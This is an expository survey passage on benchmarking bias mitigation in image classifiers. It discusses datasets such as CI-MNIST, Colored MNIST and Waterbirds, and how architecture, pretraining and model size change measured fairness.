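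The setting (0.001, 0.001) offers no such shortcut, but it leaves only 25 blue images in each class, so the effect of a small share cannot be separated from the effect of having few examples. At (0.1, 0.1), blue images are still a minority, but there are 5,000 of them, more than the whole Waterbirds training set contains. To separate the two effects, Reddy and colleagues used enlarged datasets of up to 50 million images. Since MNIST has only 70,000 digits, the largest version presumably reuses the same handwriting, so it has more blue images but no more variety in how the digits are written.

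With a pos-ratio of (0.9, 0.1), the box is on the left for 90% of even digits and 10% of odd ones. Reddy and colleagues used such images in two experiments, first with the background colour as the sensitive attribute and then with the position of the box. A network that uses only the box's position would have an accuracy of 90% in training and 50% in the test. It would have no gap between red and blue images, because colour and box position are independent, but the largest possible gap between images with the box on the left and on the right. The metrics would therefore show bias in this network only when box position is the sensitive attribute.

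A script generates the dataset, so others can extend it. *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) used it to create three defects separately: groups of different sizes, groups with different shares of each class, and classes of different sizes. The software released with the benchmark, *Codebase for Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, now also supports more than two background colours and box positions.

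### Other constructed datasets

Colored MNIST is an older idea with several versions. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, the paper that introduced the method of that name, kept all ten digits as classes and paired each with one of ten colours. They coloured the digit itself instead of the background. With $p$ as the share of images that follow the pairing, the chance that a digit $d$ gets colour $c$ is

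$$P(c\mid d)=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } c \text{ is the colour paired with } d\\[4pt] \dfrac{1-p}{9} & \text{for each of the other nine colours}\end{cases}$$

Images that follow the pairing are called aligned, and the rest conflicting. Nam and colleagues set $p$ to 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5%. They also randomly varied the shade of each of the ten colours.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses the name Colored MNIST for a very different dataset. It has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that recognised every digit would score only 75%. The colour matches the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and only 10% of the test set. A classifier that used only colour would therefore score higher than 75% in training but far lower on the test set. An MLP with standard training scored 17.1% on the test set, and one trained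 on greyscale images scored 73.0%.

A score of 17% on this test set would be hard to compare with any result on CI-MNIST. A classifier that relies entirely on colour would score 10% here, where the correlation is reversed, and 50% on the CI-MNIST test set, where there is no correlation.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the same pairing to small photographs of ten kinds of object, matching each class with one type of image damage. Nam and colleagues made two versions with 50,000 training images each. One uses effects such as snow, fog, contrast and pixelation, and the other mostly uses types of noise and blur. The network should recognize the object, but it can also learn to recognize the damage.

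The images in Waterbirds are closer to ordinary photographs. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs in which annotators had marked each bird's pixels, then pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split equally between land and water.

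With CelebA, the experimenter picks two of the 40 attributes recorded for each face that tend to occur together, and leaves the images unedited. Nam and colleagues paired blond hair with gender, and heavy makeup with gender. The strength of the correlation depends on which people are in the dataset. The experimenter can partly control it by removing photographs, which makes the dataset smaller. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* describes a version of CelebA cut down until hair colour and gender have a correlation of 0.95.

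The amount of bias can be unknown even when the dataset's builders choose which attributes to pair. For their Biased Action Recognition dataset, Nam and colleagues chose six typical pairs of action and place, such as climbing on a rock wall and diving underwater. Crowd workers sorted the photographs. Typical pairs went into the training set (1,941 images), and the rest went into the evaluation set (654 images). The photographs resemble a real problem more than coloured digits do, but they have no place labels, so a method that needs group labels cannot use them without further annotation.

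### Choices that change the result

Plain training can produce a much less accurate classifier when the correlation is stronger. On the ten-colour version of Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues measured accuracy on a test set where every digit appeared equally often in every colour. An MLP with plain training scored 77.6% when 95% of the training images were aligned, and 35.3% when 99.5% were.

The strength can also decide whether a method appears to work at all. Nam and colleagues tested HEX, a method that tries to remove texture information from the features, on the same images:

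| Aligned images | Plain training | HEX |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 62.0% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 52.0% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 41.4% |

HEX loses seven percentage points at the weakest correlation and gains six at the strongest, so a test at only one of these settings could make it look harmful or helpful. The strength of the correlation differs widely between datasets. Sarridis and colleagues list 99% to 99.9% as common shares of training images whose bias attribute matches their class in one set of coloured digits, compared with 95% in Waterbirds.

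These percentages are hard to compare between datasets because the share of images that would match by chance depends on the number of colours. With two equally common colours, 50% would match by chance, but with ten, 10% would. A share of 95% is therefore further from chance in the ten-colour dataset. Some papers call this share a "correlation of 0.95", although the usual correlation coefficient for two balanced classes and two colours would be 0.90. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) uses the clearer term "skew" for the share of training images in the majority group, and notes that in face data it can differ from class to class.

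A correlation between the label and a misleading cue does harm only if the cue is easy to learn. Nam and colleagues showed this with Colored MNIST, using a training set in which 99% of the digits had their assigned colour. Accuracy at classifying the digit fell to 50.3%, from 96.4% with unbiased training data, while accuracy at classifying the colour stayed at almost 100%. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, but the network learned colour much more readily than shape.

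They also tried to vary how easy the cue was. Changing the amount of random variation in the colours made almost no difference, probably because the ten colours remain easy to tell apart at every level they tried. Changing the severity of the damage in the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 did affect the results, with plain training scoring 35.4% at one end of the range and 22.7% at the other. This result is harder to interpret because severe damage is easier to spot but also makes the object harder to recognize.

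The number of images in each group matters separately from the percentages. If 5% of a class conflicts with the pairing, that is 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, but it would be 1,250 images per class in CI-MNIST. In the ten-colour dataset, 99.5% alignment leaves 300 conflicting images out of 60,000, or about three for each of the 90 combinations of digit and wrong colour. GroupDRO has to estimate a separate loss for each of these groups.

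Experimenters must also decide which methods may use the attribute labels. In a constructed set these labels require no annotation and are always correct, which favours methods that depend on them. Sagawa and colleagues tested GroupDRO on CelebA with labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, instead of gender. Its worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender labels and 37.8% for plain training. The method of Wang and colleagues needs attribute labels only for a small validation set, but this advantage doesn't affect its score on a benchmark that provides labels for all training images.

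Some datasets contain several misleading cues at once. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) tests methods on one of these, Multi-Color MNIST, and warns that making a network rely less on one cue may make it rely more on another, an effect that a dataset with a single cue cannot show.

The bias of the validation set is easy to overlook, but it can determine which model is chosen. Suppose an experimenter must choose between the colour-only rule and a network that recognizes digits with 88% accuracy on any background. If the validation set has the same (0.1, 0.9) bias as the training set, the experimenter will choose the colour-only rule, which scores 90% in validation but only 50% in the test. A balanced validation set would lead the experimenter to choose the network, but it also gives information about the test conditions that a real user may not have.

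Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the validation set of Waterbirds to get stable settings for their comparison. They warn that tuning for worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed one. Their validation set is about a quarter of the size of the training set, so with the training set's skew it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, and each bird would account for 7 percentage points of that group's accuracy. For CI-MNIST, Reddy and colleagues specify a balanced test set but do not state whether the validation set is balanced, even though they use its loss to decide when to stop training.

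"Average accuracy" depends on how the groups in the test set are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups in Waterbirds by their share of the training data, so the two common combinations count for 95% of the average. Nam and colleagues weight all four groups in CelebA equally. For classifiers trained to predict blond hair in CelebA without bias mitigation, Sagawa and colleagues report an average of 94.8%, and Nam and colleagues 70.3%. The two studies used different networks, but the weighting accounts for a good part of the difference. The worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' study scored 41.1%, so an equally weighted average could not have been higher than 85.3%.

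### Imitating the settings with census data

Reddy and colleagues tested whether their findings also held for real data using Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census with 30,162 people for training and 15,060 for testing. The task is to predict from 112 input features whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and age is the sensitive attribute.

Bias in data about people can't be set by recolouring, as it can with the images in CI-MNIST, so it was varied by changing how the groups were defined. Age bands were chosen so that their shares among high earners and among other people came close to the settings of CI-MNIST. For each band, the people inside it formed one group and everyone else formed the other.

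| Share of high earners and of others in the band | Ages in the band | People in the test set | People per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 25 to 43 | 7,336 | 1,834 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 32 to 35 | 1,708 | 427 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 71 to 74 | 208 | 52 |
| (0.66, 0.33) | 38 to 59 | 5,480 | 1,370 |
| (0.06, 0.36) | Under 30 | 908 | 227 |

The test sets shrank because they had to be balanced, with the same number of people in all four combinations of age group and income, so the rarest combination limited their size. For the band from 71 to 74, that combination had only 52 people, which allowed a test set of 4 × 52 = 208. If the true positive rate in a group of 52 is 75%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 6 percentage points, and the gap between two such groups by about 8.5 points. In CI-MNIST, with 2,500 images per combination, the gap would typically move by about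 1.2 points.

Moving the age band also changes more than the ratio. The (0.5, 0.5) setting compares people aged 25 to 43 with everyone younger or older, while the (0.01, 0.01) setting compares people in their early seventies with everyone else. The two groups differ in many ways besides size, and each setting has a different test set. Constructed data are meant to avoid this problem.

The correlation is also much weaker than in CI-MNIST. A quarter of the people in the training set are high earners. In the (0.06, 0.36) setting, the closest match to (0.1, 0.9) that Reddy and colleagues found, about 5% of people under 30 are high earners, compared with about 33% of everyone else. A classifier given only the age group would therefore be most accurate if it predicted "low income" for both groups. Age can still influence predictions in combination with other features, but it is not a shortcut comparable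 to a background colour that predicts the right label 90% of the time.

Reddy and colleagues could not reproduce the most extreme colour settings or the small-box experiments on Adult. Each feature, including age, takes up one of the 112 inputs, so the data have no equivalent of one cue that fills the image and another that covers 16 pixels.

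## How much does the architecture change the measured bias?

On the coloured digits of CI-MNIST, replacing a plain MLP with a plain CNN helped the rare group almost as much as the best mitigation method did. Reddy and colleagues trained about 3,000 models on CI-MNIST and the census data. They compared the two plain networks with four variants of LAFTR, two of CFair, and FFVAE. They averaged each setting over three random seeds and reported the best average for each metric separately.

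The table gives accuracy on test images with a blue background, as blue images become rarer in both classes of the training data. LAFTR-EqOpp0 is the variant designed to equalize false positive rates. In the last column, the training set has only 25 blue images per class. All five models scored at least 0.91 on red images throughout.

| Model | Encoder | 50% blue | 10% blue | 1% blue | 0.1% blue |
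|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | Fully connected | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Plain CNN | Convolutional | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LAFTR-EqOpp0 | Fully connected | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CFair | Fully connected | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| FFVAE | Convolutional | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

The two plain networks differ only in the encoder, so the 30-point gap between them in the last column is an effect of the network, including its size, since the CNN has more weights. The plain MLP, LAFTR and CFair all have fully connected encoders, so comparing them isolates the effect of the method. LAFTR improves on the plain MLP by 31 points and CFair by 2. FFVAE is best compared with the plain CNN, because both are convolutional, and FFVAE does 37 points worse. This comparison is less exact because the layers are not identical and FFVAE trains its encoder to reconstruct images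 instead of classifying them.

LAFTR's measured gain is 31 points over the plain MLP but only 1 point over the plain CNN, so it depends heavily on the baseline. LAFTR and the plain CNN differ in both method and encoder, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Testing whether LAFTR helps a CNN would require training it with a CNN encoder, which Reddy and colleagues did not do. The gains from LAFTR and the CNN might add up, or the CNN might already provide most of LAFTR's benefit.

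Weight sharing is a plausible reason for the CNN's lead. Its first layer applies each filter at 256 positions in an image, so 50 blue images give a filter 12,800 blue patches to learn from, although many of them look alike. A first-layer weight in the MLP receives one value per image, so the same images give it 50 values. Reddy and colleagues did not test this explanation, and FFVAE's poor result suggests that convolution is not enough if the training objective is different.

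### A score that no trained model achieved

Reporting the best result for each metric favours methods with more settings to choose from. Reddy and colleagues tried five adversary strengths each for LAFTR and CFair, and nine combinations of coefficients for FFVAE. The plain networks have no such coefficients.

It can also produce scores that no model could achieve on a balanced test set. With 25 blue images per class, CFair scored 0.94 on equalized odds and 0.66 on demographic parity, where 1 is perfect, so the gaps are 0.06 and 0.34. In a balanced test set, half of the images of each colour are positive, so the positive prediction rate for each colour is the average of its true and false positive rates. The demographic parity gap therefore cannot be larger than the equalized odds gap, which is the mean of the gaps in those two rates.

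The 0.94 is probably an average of the best true positive gap from one setting and the best false positive gap from another. If so, each of those settings had a large gap on the other rate, and CFair never came close to equalized odds on these images.

### When colour predicts the digit

The CNN's advantage shrinks when the background colour is a shortcut. The next table shows results for two correlated training sets, labelled as before by the shares of even and odd digits that are blue. The LAFTR results are for the variant that aims for equal true positive rates.

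| Model | Accuracy, (0.1, 0.9) | Demographic parity, (0.1, 0.9) | Accuracy, (0.01, 0.99) | Demographic parity, (0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Plain CNN | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| LAFTR-EqOpp1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| CFair | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| FFVAE | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

At the weaker correlation, the CNN leads the MLP by 7 points in accuracy and 14 in demographic parity, but both fail at the stronger one. LAFTR uses the same type of encoder as the MLP, yet it beats the plain CNN in both settings, so here the method matters more than the network. Its score of 0.67 is still poor, since guessing would score 0.50.

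These results fit the idea that weight sharing helps a network learn from few examples but doesn't stop it from relying on a colour that predicts 99% of the labels. Reddy and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict the background colour from each network's features. For the plain CNN, this classifier was right 56% of the time when colour was unrelated to the digit, 85% at (0.1, 0.9) and 100% at (0.01, 0.99). The CNN had largely discarded colour in the first case but kept it when it helped predict the digit. For the plain MLP, the figures were 91%, 96% and 98%.

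For the LAFTR variant in the table, the colour classifier was right at least 97% of the time in all three settings. LAFTR reduced the bias even though its adversary almost completely failed to hide colour in the features. This is the main evidence for Reddy and colleagues' suspicion that such methods work by balancing the groups in the loss.

The methods ranked differently again when the sensitive attribute was the position of the small grey box, which was on the left for 90% of even digits and 10% of odd ones. The plain MLP scored 0.76 on demographic parity and the plain CNN 0.82. LAFTR's variants scored 0.86 or 0.87, and FFVAE scored 0.54. CFair did best, at 0.99, although it had been no better than the plain MLP against a correlated background colour.

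The same images looked almost unbiased when the background colour was the sensitive attribute. Every model scored at least 0.96 on demographic parity, although the box lowered the accuracy of nearly all of them.

Dataset size can change the order as well, as the detailed results from the enlarged datasets show. Blue images make up 0.1% of each:

| Size of the training set | Plain CNN, blue images | LAFTR-EqOpp0, blue images |
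|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 10 times | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 100 times | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 times | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The CNN leads by 12 points at ten times the original size, and LAFTR leads by 11 points at a thousand times. The result on the largest dataset fits the earlier explanation (too small a share for the CNN, too few examples for LAFTR), but the CNN's rise and fall and LAFTR's initial drop do not. Some of these changes may be noise, since almost every method gave unstable results across the three seeds in at least some experiments. LAFTR was the most stable.

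The census experiments have the same problem with encoders, though it is less visible. None of them used a CNN, but each method kept the layer sizes from its original paper. LAFTR's encoder had a single layer of 8 units, CFair's had a single layer of 60, and the plain MLP's had three layers of 32, 32 and 16. LAFTR therefore had about 900 encoder weights, compared with 5,100 for the plain MLP and 6,700 for CFair.

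When the rare group was people aged 71 to 74, accuracy in that group was 0.66 for the plain MLP, 0.56 for LAFTR-EqOpp0 and 0.73 for CFair. LAFTR did better than CFair on rare blue digits, and the reversal could be due to the data or to LAFTR's tiny encoder. CFair-EO, the variant without class weights in the classifier's loss, scored 0.67, so most of CFair's gain over the MLP came from the class weights. They matter here because high earners make up only a quarter of the training examples but half of the test examples.

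### Searching for a fairer face-recognition network

Two encoders are too few to tell how much architecture matters in general. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) compared 29 architectures on CelebA and on VGGFace2, a larger collection of face photographs. They tested face identification, where a system looks for other photographs of the same person, so they judged the networks on their features instead of on a class label.

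For each photograph, they counted how many photographs of other people were closer to it in the feature space than the nearest other photograph of the same person. This count is the photograph's rank, and a rank of zero is a correct match. Their main measure of bias, rank disparity, is the difference between the average ranks for men and women.

Each architecture was trained 9 to 13 times with different loss functions, optimizers and learning rates, for a total of 355 runs. Among models with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. Choosing the most accurate network is therefore an unreliable way to find one with low rank disparity.

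Dooley and colleagues then searched for networks that were good at both. They started from an existing design, the Dual Path Network, whose repeated block contains three operations. Each operation had nine options, giving 729 possible architectures. They also searched over the loss function, optimizer and learning rate.

They compared the result with three mitigation methods made for face recognition. The Flipped method randomly changes training labels in the group with better accuracy, Angular sets a different margin between identities for each group, and SensitiveNets trains an extra network to remove sensitive information from the features. The table shows rank disparity (lower is better) on VGGFace2.

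| Network | No method | Flipped | Angular | SensitiveNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Dual Path Network | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| ReXNet | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Swin | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Without any mitigation method, the new network had a smaller disparity than the three standard ones, and its error of 3.66% was close to the lowest, 3.56%. No combination of a standard network and a mitigation method beat it on either measure. Angular closed most of the gap in disparity for Swin, bringing it to 0.25, but made the Dual Path Network worse.

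The contrast was more extreme on CelebA. Flipped lowered the disparity of one network found by the search from 2.18 to 0.03 but raised that of another from 1.96 to 4.50. Both networks came from the same family of 729.

The experiments by Dooley and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that biases are inherent to architectures, because their search changed the training settings together with the architecture. The search also selected directly for a small disparity between men and women, whereas the standard networks had only a few preset combinations of settings. The choice of search algorithm mattered too, since two others produced networks with disparities of 0.41 and 0.60 on VGGFace2, worse than any standard network in the table that used no mitigation method.

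A classifier could predict gender from the new network's last layer with 70% accuracy, compared with 86% to 91% for versions of the Dual Path Network. The new network also had smaller disparities by race and by age on two other datasets, although the search had used only gender. These smaller disparities make it less likely that the search merely fitted quirks of one validation set.

### Vision transformers against CNNs

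A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and repeatedly mixes information between them using self-attention, which computes how much each patch should draw on every other patch. A 384 by 384 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 576 patches, and any two can influence each other directly from the first layer. A CNN combines information from nearby pixels first and connects distant parts of the image only after several layers.

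Researchers rarely train either kind of network from scratch on a small dataset such as Waterbirds. They start with a network that has already learned to classify a large, general collection of photographs (pretraining), then continue training it on the new task (fine-tuning). Two networks may therefore differ in their architecture, pretraining images or pretraining procedure.

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared transformers and CNNs pretrained on either ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million images, or ImageNet-21k, which has 12.8 million in the version they describe. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after plain training, for a transformer with 22 million weights and a CNN with 24 million.

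| Pretraining images | Transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-1k | 46.7% | 63.5% |

The transformer leads by 10 points after pretraining on the larger image set and trails by 17 after pretraining on the smaller one. Changing the transformer's pretraining moved its accuracy by 39 points, far more than changing the architecture did in either row. The two transformers also had different data augmentation in pretraining, so the number of images alone does not explain the 39 points.

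Three years later, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) repeated the comparison under tighter controls in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*. They tuned four CNNs and four transformers over the same grid of settings. Each model had 20 to 30 million weights and was pretrained on ImageNet-1k. They averaged worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds over 16 seeds.

| CNN | Worst group | Transformer | Worst group |
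|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | ViT-S | 43.7% |
| BiT-S | 42.4% | DeiT3-S | 51.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.7% | Swin-T | 52.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | 51.9% | Hiera-T | 43.6% |

The best CNN and the best transformer are practically tied. The CNNs differ by up to 17.5 points, with the newer designs ahead. ViT-S and DeiT3-S have the same architecture but differ by 8 points because they were trained differently. A study that compared only ResNet-50 and Swin-T would have found an 18-point advantage for transformers, while one that compared only ConvNeXtV2-T and ViT-S would have found an 8-point advantage for CNNs.

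Zhang and colleagues present this as a refutation of Ghosal and colleagues, but they did not test the earlier claim that transformers have an advantage after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. Their results do contradict the earlier finding that transformers are much worse after pretraining on ImageNet-1k. BiT, the CNN family in the first study, scored higher than the small DeiT transformer there (63.5% against 46.7%) but lower in the second study (42.4% against 51.5%).

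Zhang and colleagues attribute the DeiT improvement to their tuning, but they also list a newer version of DeiT, whose pretraining may have contributed. The scores may be low overall because the networks were trained on too little data. For their main experiments, on privacy attacks, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on half of the data. If the accuracies come from those networks, the training sets contained only about 28 waterbirds on land.

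*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) is the better test of architecture under large-scale pretraining. They trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays, with many combinations of architecture and pretraining. With plain training, ConvNeXt Large, a CNN pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.3% for the best transformer of Ghosal and colleagues. Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between CNNs and transformers in any of their experiments.

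*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of transformer failures, describes a similar history in research on other kinds of robustness. Early claims that vision transformers were more robust often rested on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller CNNs. In more controlled tests, CNNs did as well as transformers or better on images deliberately altered to cause errors. Transformers were still more accurate on some unusual natural photographs, scoring 28.1% on one test set where comparable CNNs scored 6.5%.

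### The case that transformers amplify gender bias

Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*, reached the opposite conclusion from Ghosal and colleagues. They collected photographs of chief executives, engineers, nurses and school teachers, and built two training sets of 3,600 images. One had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. In the other, 90% of the executives and engineers were men, and 90% of the nurses and teachers were women. They trained four CNNs and four transformers five times on each set, and tested all 80 resulting models on balanced images.

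They measured how much overall accuracy differed between the two versions of a network. This difference averaged 0.11 for the CNNs and 0.17 for the transformers. Unlike the metrics defined earlier, it doesn't compare accuracy for men with accuracy for women.

Mandal and colleagues also trained the two architectures differently. They fine-tuned only the last two convolutional blocks and the new final layers of the CNNs, but fine-tuned all layers of the transformers, with a very small learning rate. The transformers also learned the task badly. After balanced training, their accuracy was roughly 40% to 50%, compared with 50% to 75% for the CNNs, in a task where guessing scores 25%. These accuracies are calculated from the reported drops, which Mandal and colleagues give both in absolute terms and as a percentage of the accuracy after balanced training.

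After training on the skewed set, the transformers scored below 30% on the balanced test. A classifier that looked only at gender would score 25%, so heavy reliance on gender could explain this result. The transformers could also have barely learned to recognize the occupations.

Mandal and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text and is available with either a CNN or a transformer as its image encoder. This comparison is cleaner because they used ready-made encoders from one developer without fine-tuning them. They asked each version to choose among 100 occupations for photographs of men and women. The three most frequent choices made up 59% of the answers for women with transformer encoders and 52.5% with CNN encoders. For men, the figures were 48% and 46.5%. The differences are small, and one of the two CNNs had a higher figure for women than one of the two transformers.

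Both papers explain their findings by global attention, which lets each patch draw on the whole image. Ghosal and colleagues say it reduces bias by helping a transformer find the bird wherever it is, while Mandal and colleagues say it increases bias by helping a transformer gather more clues about a person's gender. Since global attention is used to explain both results, it doesn't predict much by itself. The explanation would also have to specify whether the misleading cue or the relevant one is easier for the network to extract.

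Ghosal and colleagues tried to test their explanation by limiting how far patches could attend in a transformer fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell steadily as the permitted distance shrank, and with the tightest limit the network failed completely on the smallest group. However, they restricted attention only at test time. The network had learned to work with global attention, so the restriction could lower its accuracy even if a network trained with local attention would have done just as well. Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, tied for first place in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

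Another experiment helps explain why the pretrained transformers did well. Ghosal and colleagues removed images of waterbirds on land from the training set until about five were left. A transformer and a CNN both got worse, but the CNN got worse faster and was close to chance with 90% of these images gone. This suggests that the transformer needed fewer counterexamples to learn that the background is unreliable, though good pretrained features could have this effect in either architecture.

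### Separating the features from the last layer

Izmailov and colleagues also applied DFR, which retrains only the last layer, to each of their models to find out whether a low score came from the encoder or from that layer. If worst-group accuracy is high after retraining, the encoder had already learned the features needed for the task.

On Waterbirds, ResNet-50 scored 68.8% with plain training and 90.6% with GroupDRO. After DFR, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%, so GroupDRO had improved how the model used its features, not the features themselves. Architecture and pretraining did affect the features. On three of the four image datasets, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with average accuracy across models, for both CNNs and transformers.

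Before DFR, worst-group accuracy was much less closely related to average accuracy. On Waterbirds, many of the models had a worst-group accuracy of around 20% despite different average accuracies. On CelebA, the best worst-group accuracy before DFR was 51%, from a ResNet-101 that was less accurate on average than the largest ConvNeXt. The ranking of architectures therefore depends on whether the last layer has been corrected, so a benchmark of uncorrected networks partly reflects incidental differences between their last layers.

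To isolate the effect of pretraining, Izmailov and colleagues kept ResNet-50 fixed and changed only its starting weights. They compared random weights with four kinds of ImageNet-1k pretraining, one that used class labels and three that did not. Random weights gave clearly worse results on Waterbirds and on satellite images, even after DFR. The gap was much smaller on CelebA, which has far more training images than Waterbirds. The four kinds of pretraining differed less from one another, with labelled pretraining slightly ahead.

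Izmailov and colleagues also tested encoders that had not been trained on Waterbirds, training only a new last layer on balanced Waterbirds images. With a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. With a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on a larger image collection, it was 94.0%, and fine-tuning the encoder on Waterbirds added 0.3 points. The larger collection includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so a high score on Waterbirds can mean that the encoder learned about birds during pretraining. They therefore advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features.

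### Larger networks

Adding parameters to a network can increase or reduce its bias, depending on how it is trained. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained ten-layer CNNs on CelebA with reweighting, increasing the width in steps from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had an error of 25.6% in its worst group. The networks large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

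They found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, where they trained simple classifiers on fixed features from a pretrained CNN. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a classifier that used 90 random combinations of those features. Among classifiers that fitted the training set perfectly, the lowest was 42.4%. With plain training, worst-group error was high at every size.

To help find out why, they generated 3,000 artificial data points with 100 core features that depend on the label and 100 spurious features that depend on the attribute. The label and attribute match for 90% of the points. The core features are very noisy, while the spurious ones are clear.

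A network's size affects which features it learns when a spurious attribute disagrees with the label on 10% of the training points. In a set of 3,000 points, a rule that uses only the spurious features misclassifies those 300 points, while the best rule that uses only the core features misclassifies about 16%, or 476. A network large enough to memorize the misclassified points can reach zero training error with either rule, but it has fewer points to memorize with the spurious one. A small network can't memorize them. If reweighting gives the 300 points where label and attribute disagree half of the total weight, the small network's weighted error is 50% with the spurious rule and still about 16% with the core rule.

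If this account is right, larger models should stop increasing worst-group error when the groups are balanced or the spurious features carry little information. Sagawa and colleagues confirmed both predictions in simulations, and with balanced groups the largest models had the lowest worst-group error. The account also gives a reason to undersample instead of reweighting, because a shortcut that fails on half of the remaining data no longer reduces the number of examples the model has to memorize. A large network trained on an undersampled set with less than 5% of the data did about as well, on average and in the worst group, as a small network trained on all of the data with reweighting.

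Pretraining also changes the effect of model size. In the study by Ghosal and colleagues, larger transformers did better on Waterbirds after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, with worst-group accuracies of 71.7%, 85.5% and 89.3% for 6, 22 and 86 million weights. The two larger ones fitted every training image, so by the reasoning above they could have used the background and memorized the exceptions. After pretraining on ImageNet-1k, the same three sizes scored 41.8%, 46.7% and 44.6%, and the largest CNN did worse than the smallest. A possible explanation is that extensive pretraining makes the bird as easy to recognize as the background, which removes the advantage of relying on the background.

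On CI-MNIST, Reddy and colleagues found no effect of model size, but they only widened the final classifier from 32 to 64 units and left the encoder unchanged. Their result is weak evidence about the effect of larger changes.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, approached the question mathematically. They studied a simplified network with one hidden layer of fixed random weights and no nonlinear step, for which they could calculate the expected error in each group. With $R_s$ as the error on group $s$, $\hat f$ as a model trained on both groups and $\hat f_s$ as a model trained on group $s$ alone, they define bias amplification as

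$$\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}\,R_2(\hat f)-\mathbb{E}\,R_1(\hat f)\big|}{\big|\mathbb{E}\,R_2(\hat f_2)-\mathbb{E}\,R_1(\hat f_1)\big|}$$

A value above 1 means that training on both groups together produces a larger gap than training a separate model for each. This can happen even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no spurious correlation. The size of this effect depends on the number of weights relative to the number of examples, and on how strongly training penalizes large weights. Subramonian and colleagues also found gaps that remain no matter how many weights the network has. Real networks are nonlinear and learn their hidden layers, so the exact values may not carry over, but the theory gives no reason to expect that a larger model will eventually close the gap.

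## Do a method's gains transfer to another model?

Reddy and colleagues never trained LAFTR with a CNN encoder, so CNN users can't tell from its large gain over a plain MLP whether to adopt it.

Papers use "transfer" for three separate questions: whether a method still helps when a model with another architecture is trained with it, whether the ranking of methods stays the same on that architecture, and whether a new model trained from a debiased model also lacks the bias. The answers can differ, so each question needs its own measure.

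### A measure for each question

To find out whether a method still helps, we compare it with plain training on the same network. If $S(m,n)$ is the score of network $n$ trained with method $m$, the gain is

$$G(m,n)=S(m,n)-S(\text{plain},n)$$

For a gap between groups, where lower is better, the subtraction goes the other way, so a positive gain always means an improvement.

The figures in this example are invented:

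| Network | Worst-group accuracy, plain training | Worst-group accuracy, with the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| CNN | 90% | 92% | 2 points |

A paper that tested only the MLP would report a gain ten times as large as a paper that tested only the CNN, and both would be correct. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since the CNN could gain at most 10 points. We can adjust for this by dividing each gain by the errors that plain training left. The method is still weaker on the CNN, where it removes a fifth of the errors in the worst group, compared with half on the MLP. Comparing the plain MLP with a CNN trained using the method would give a misleading gain of 32 points, most of which comes from the change of network.

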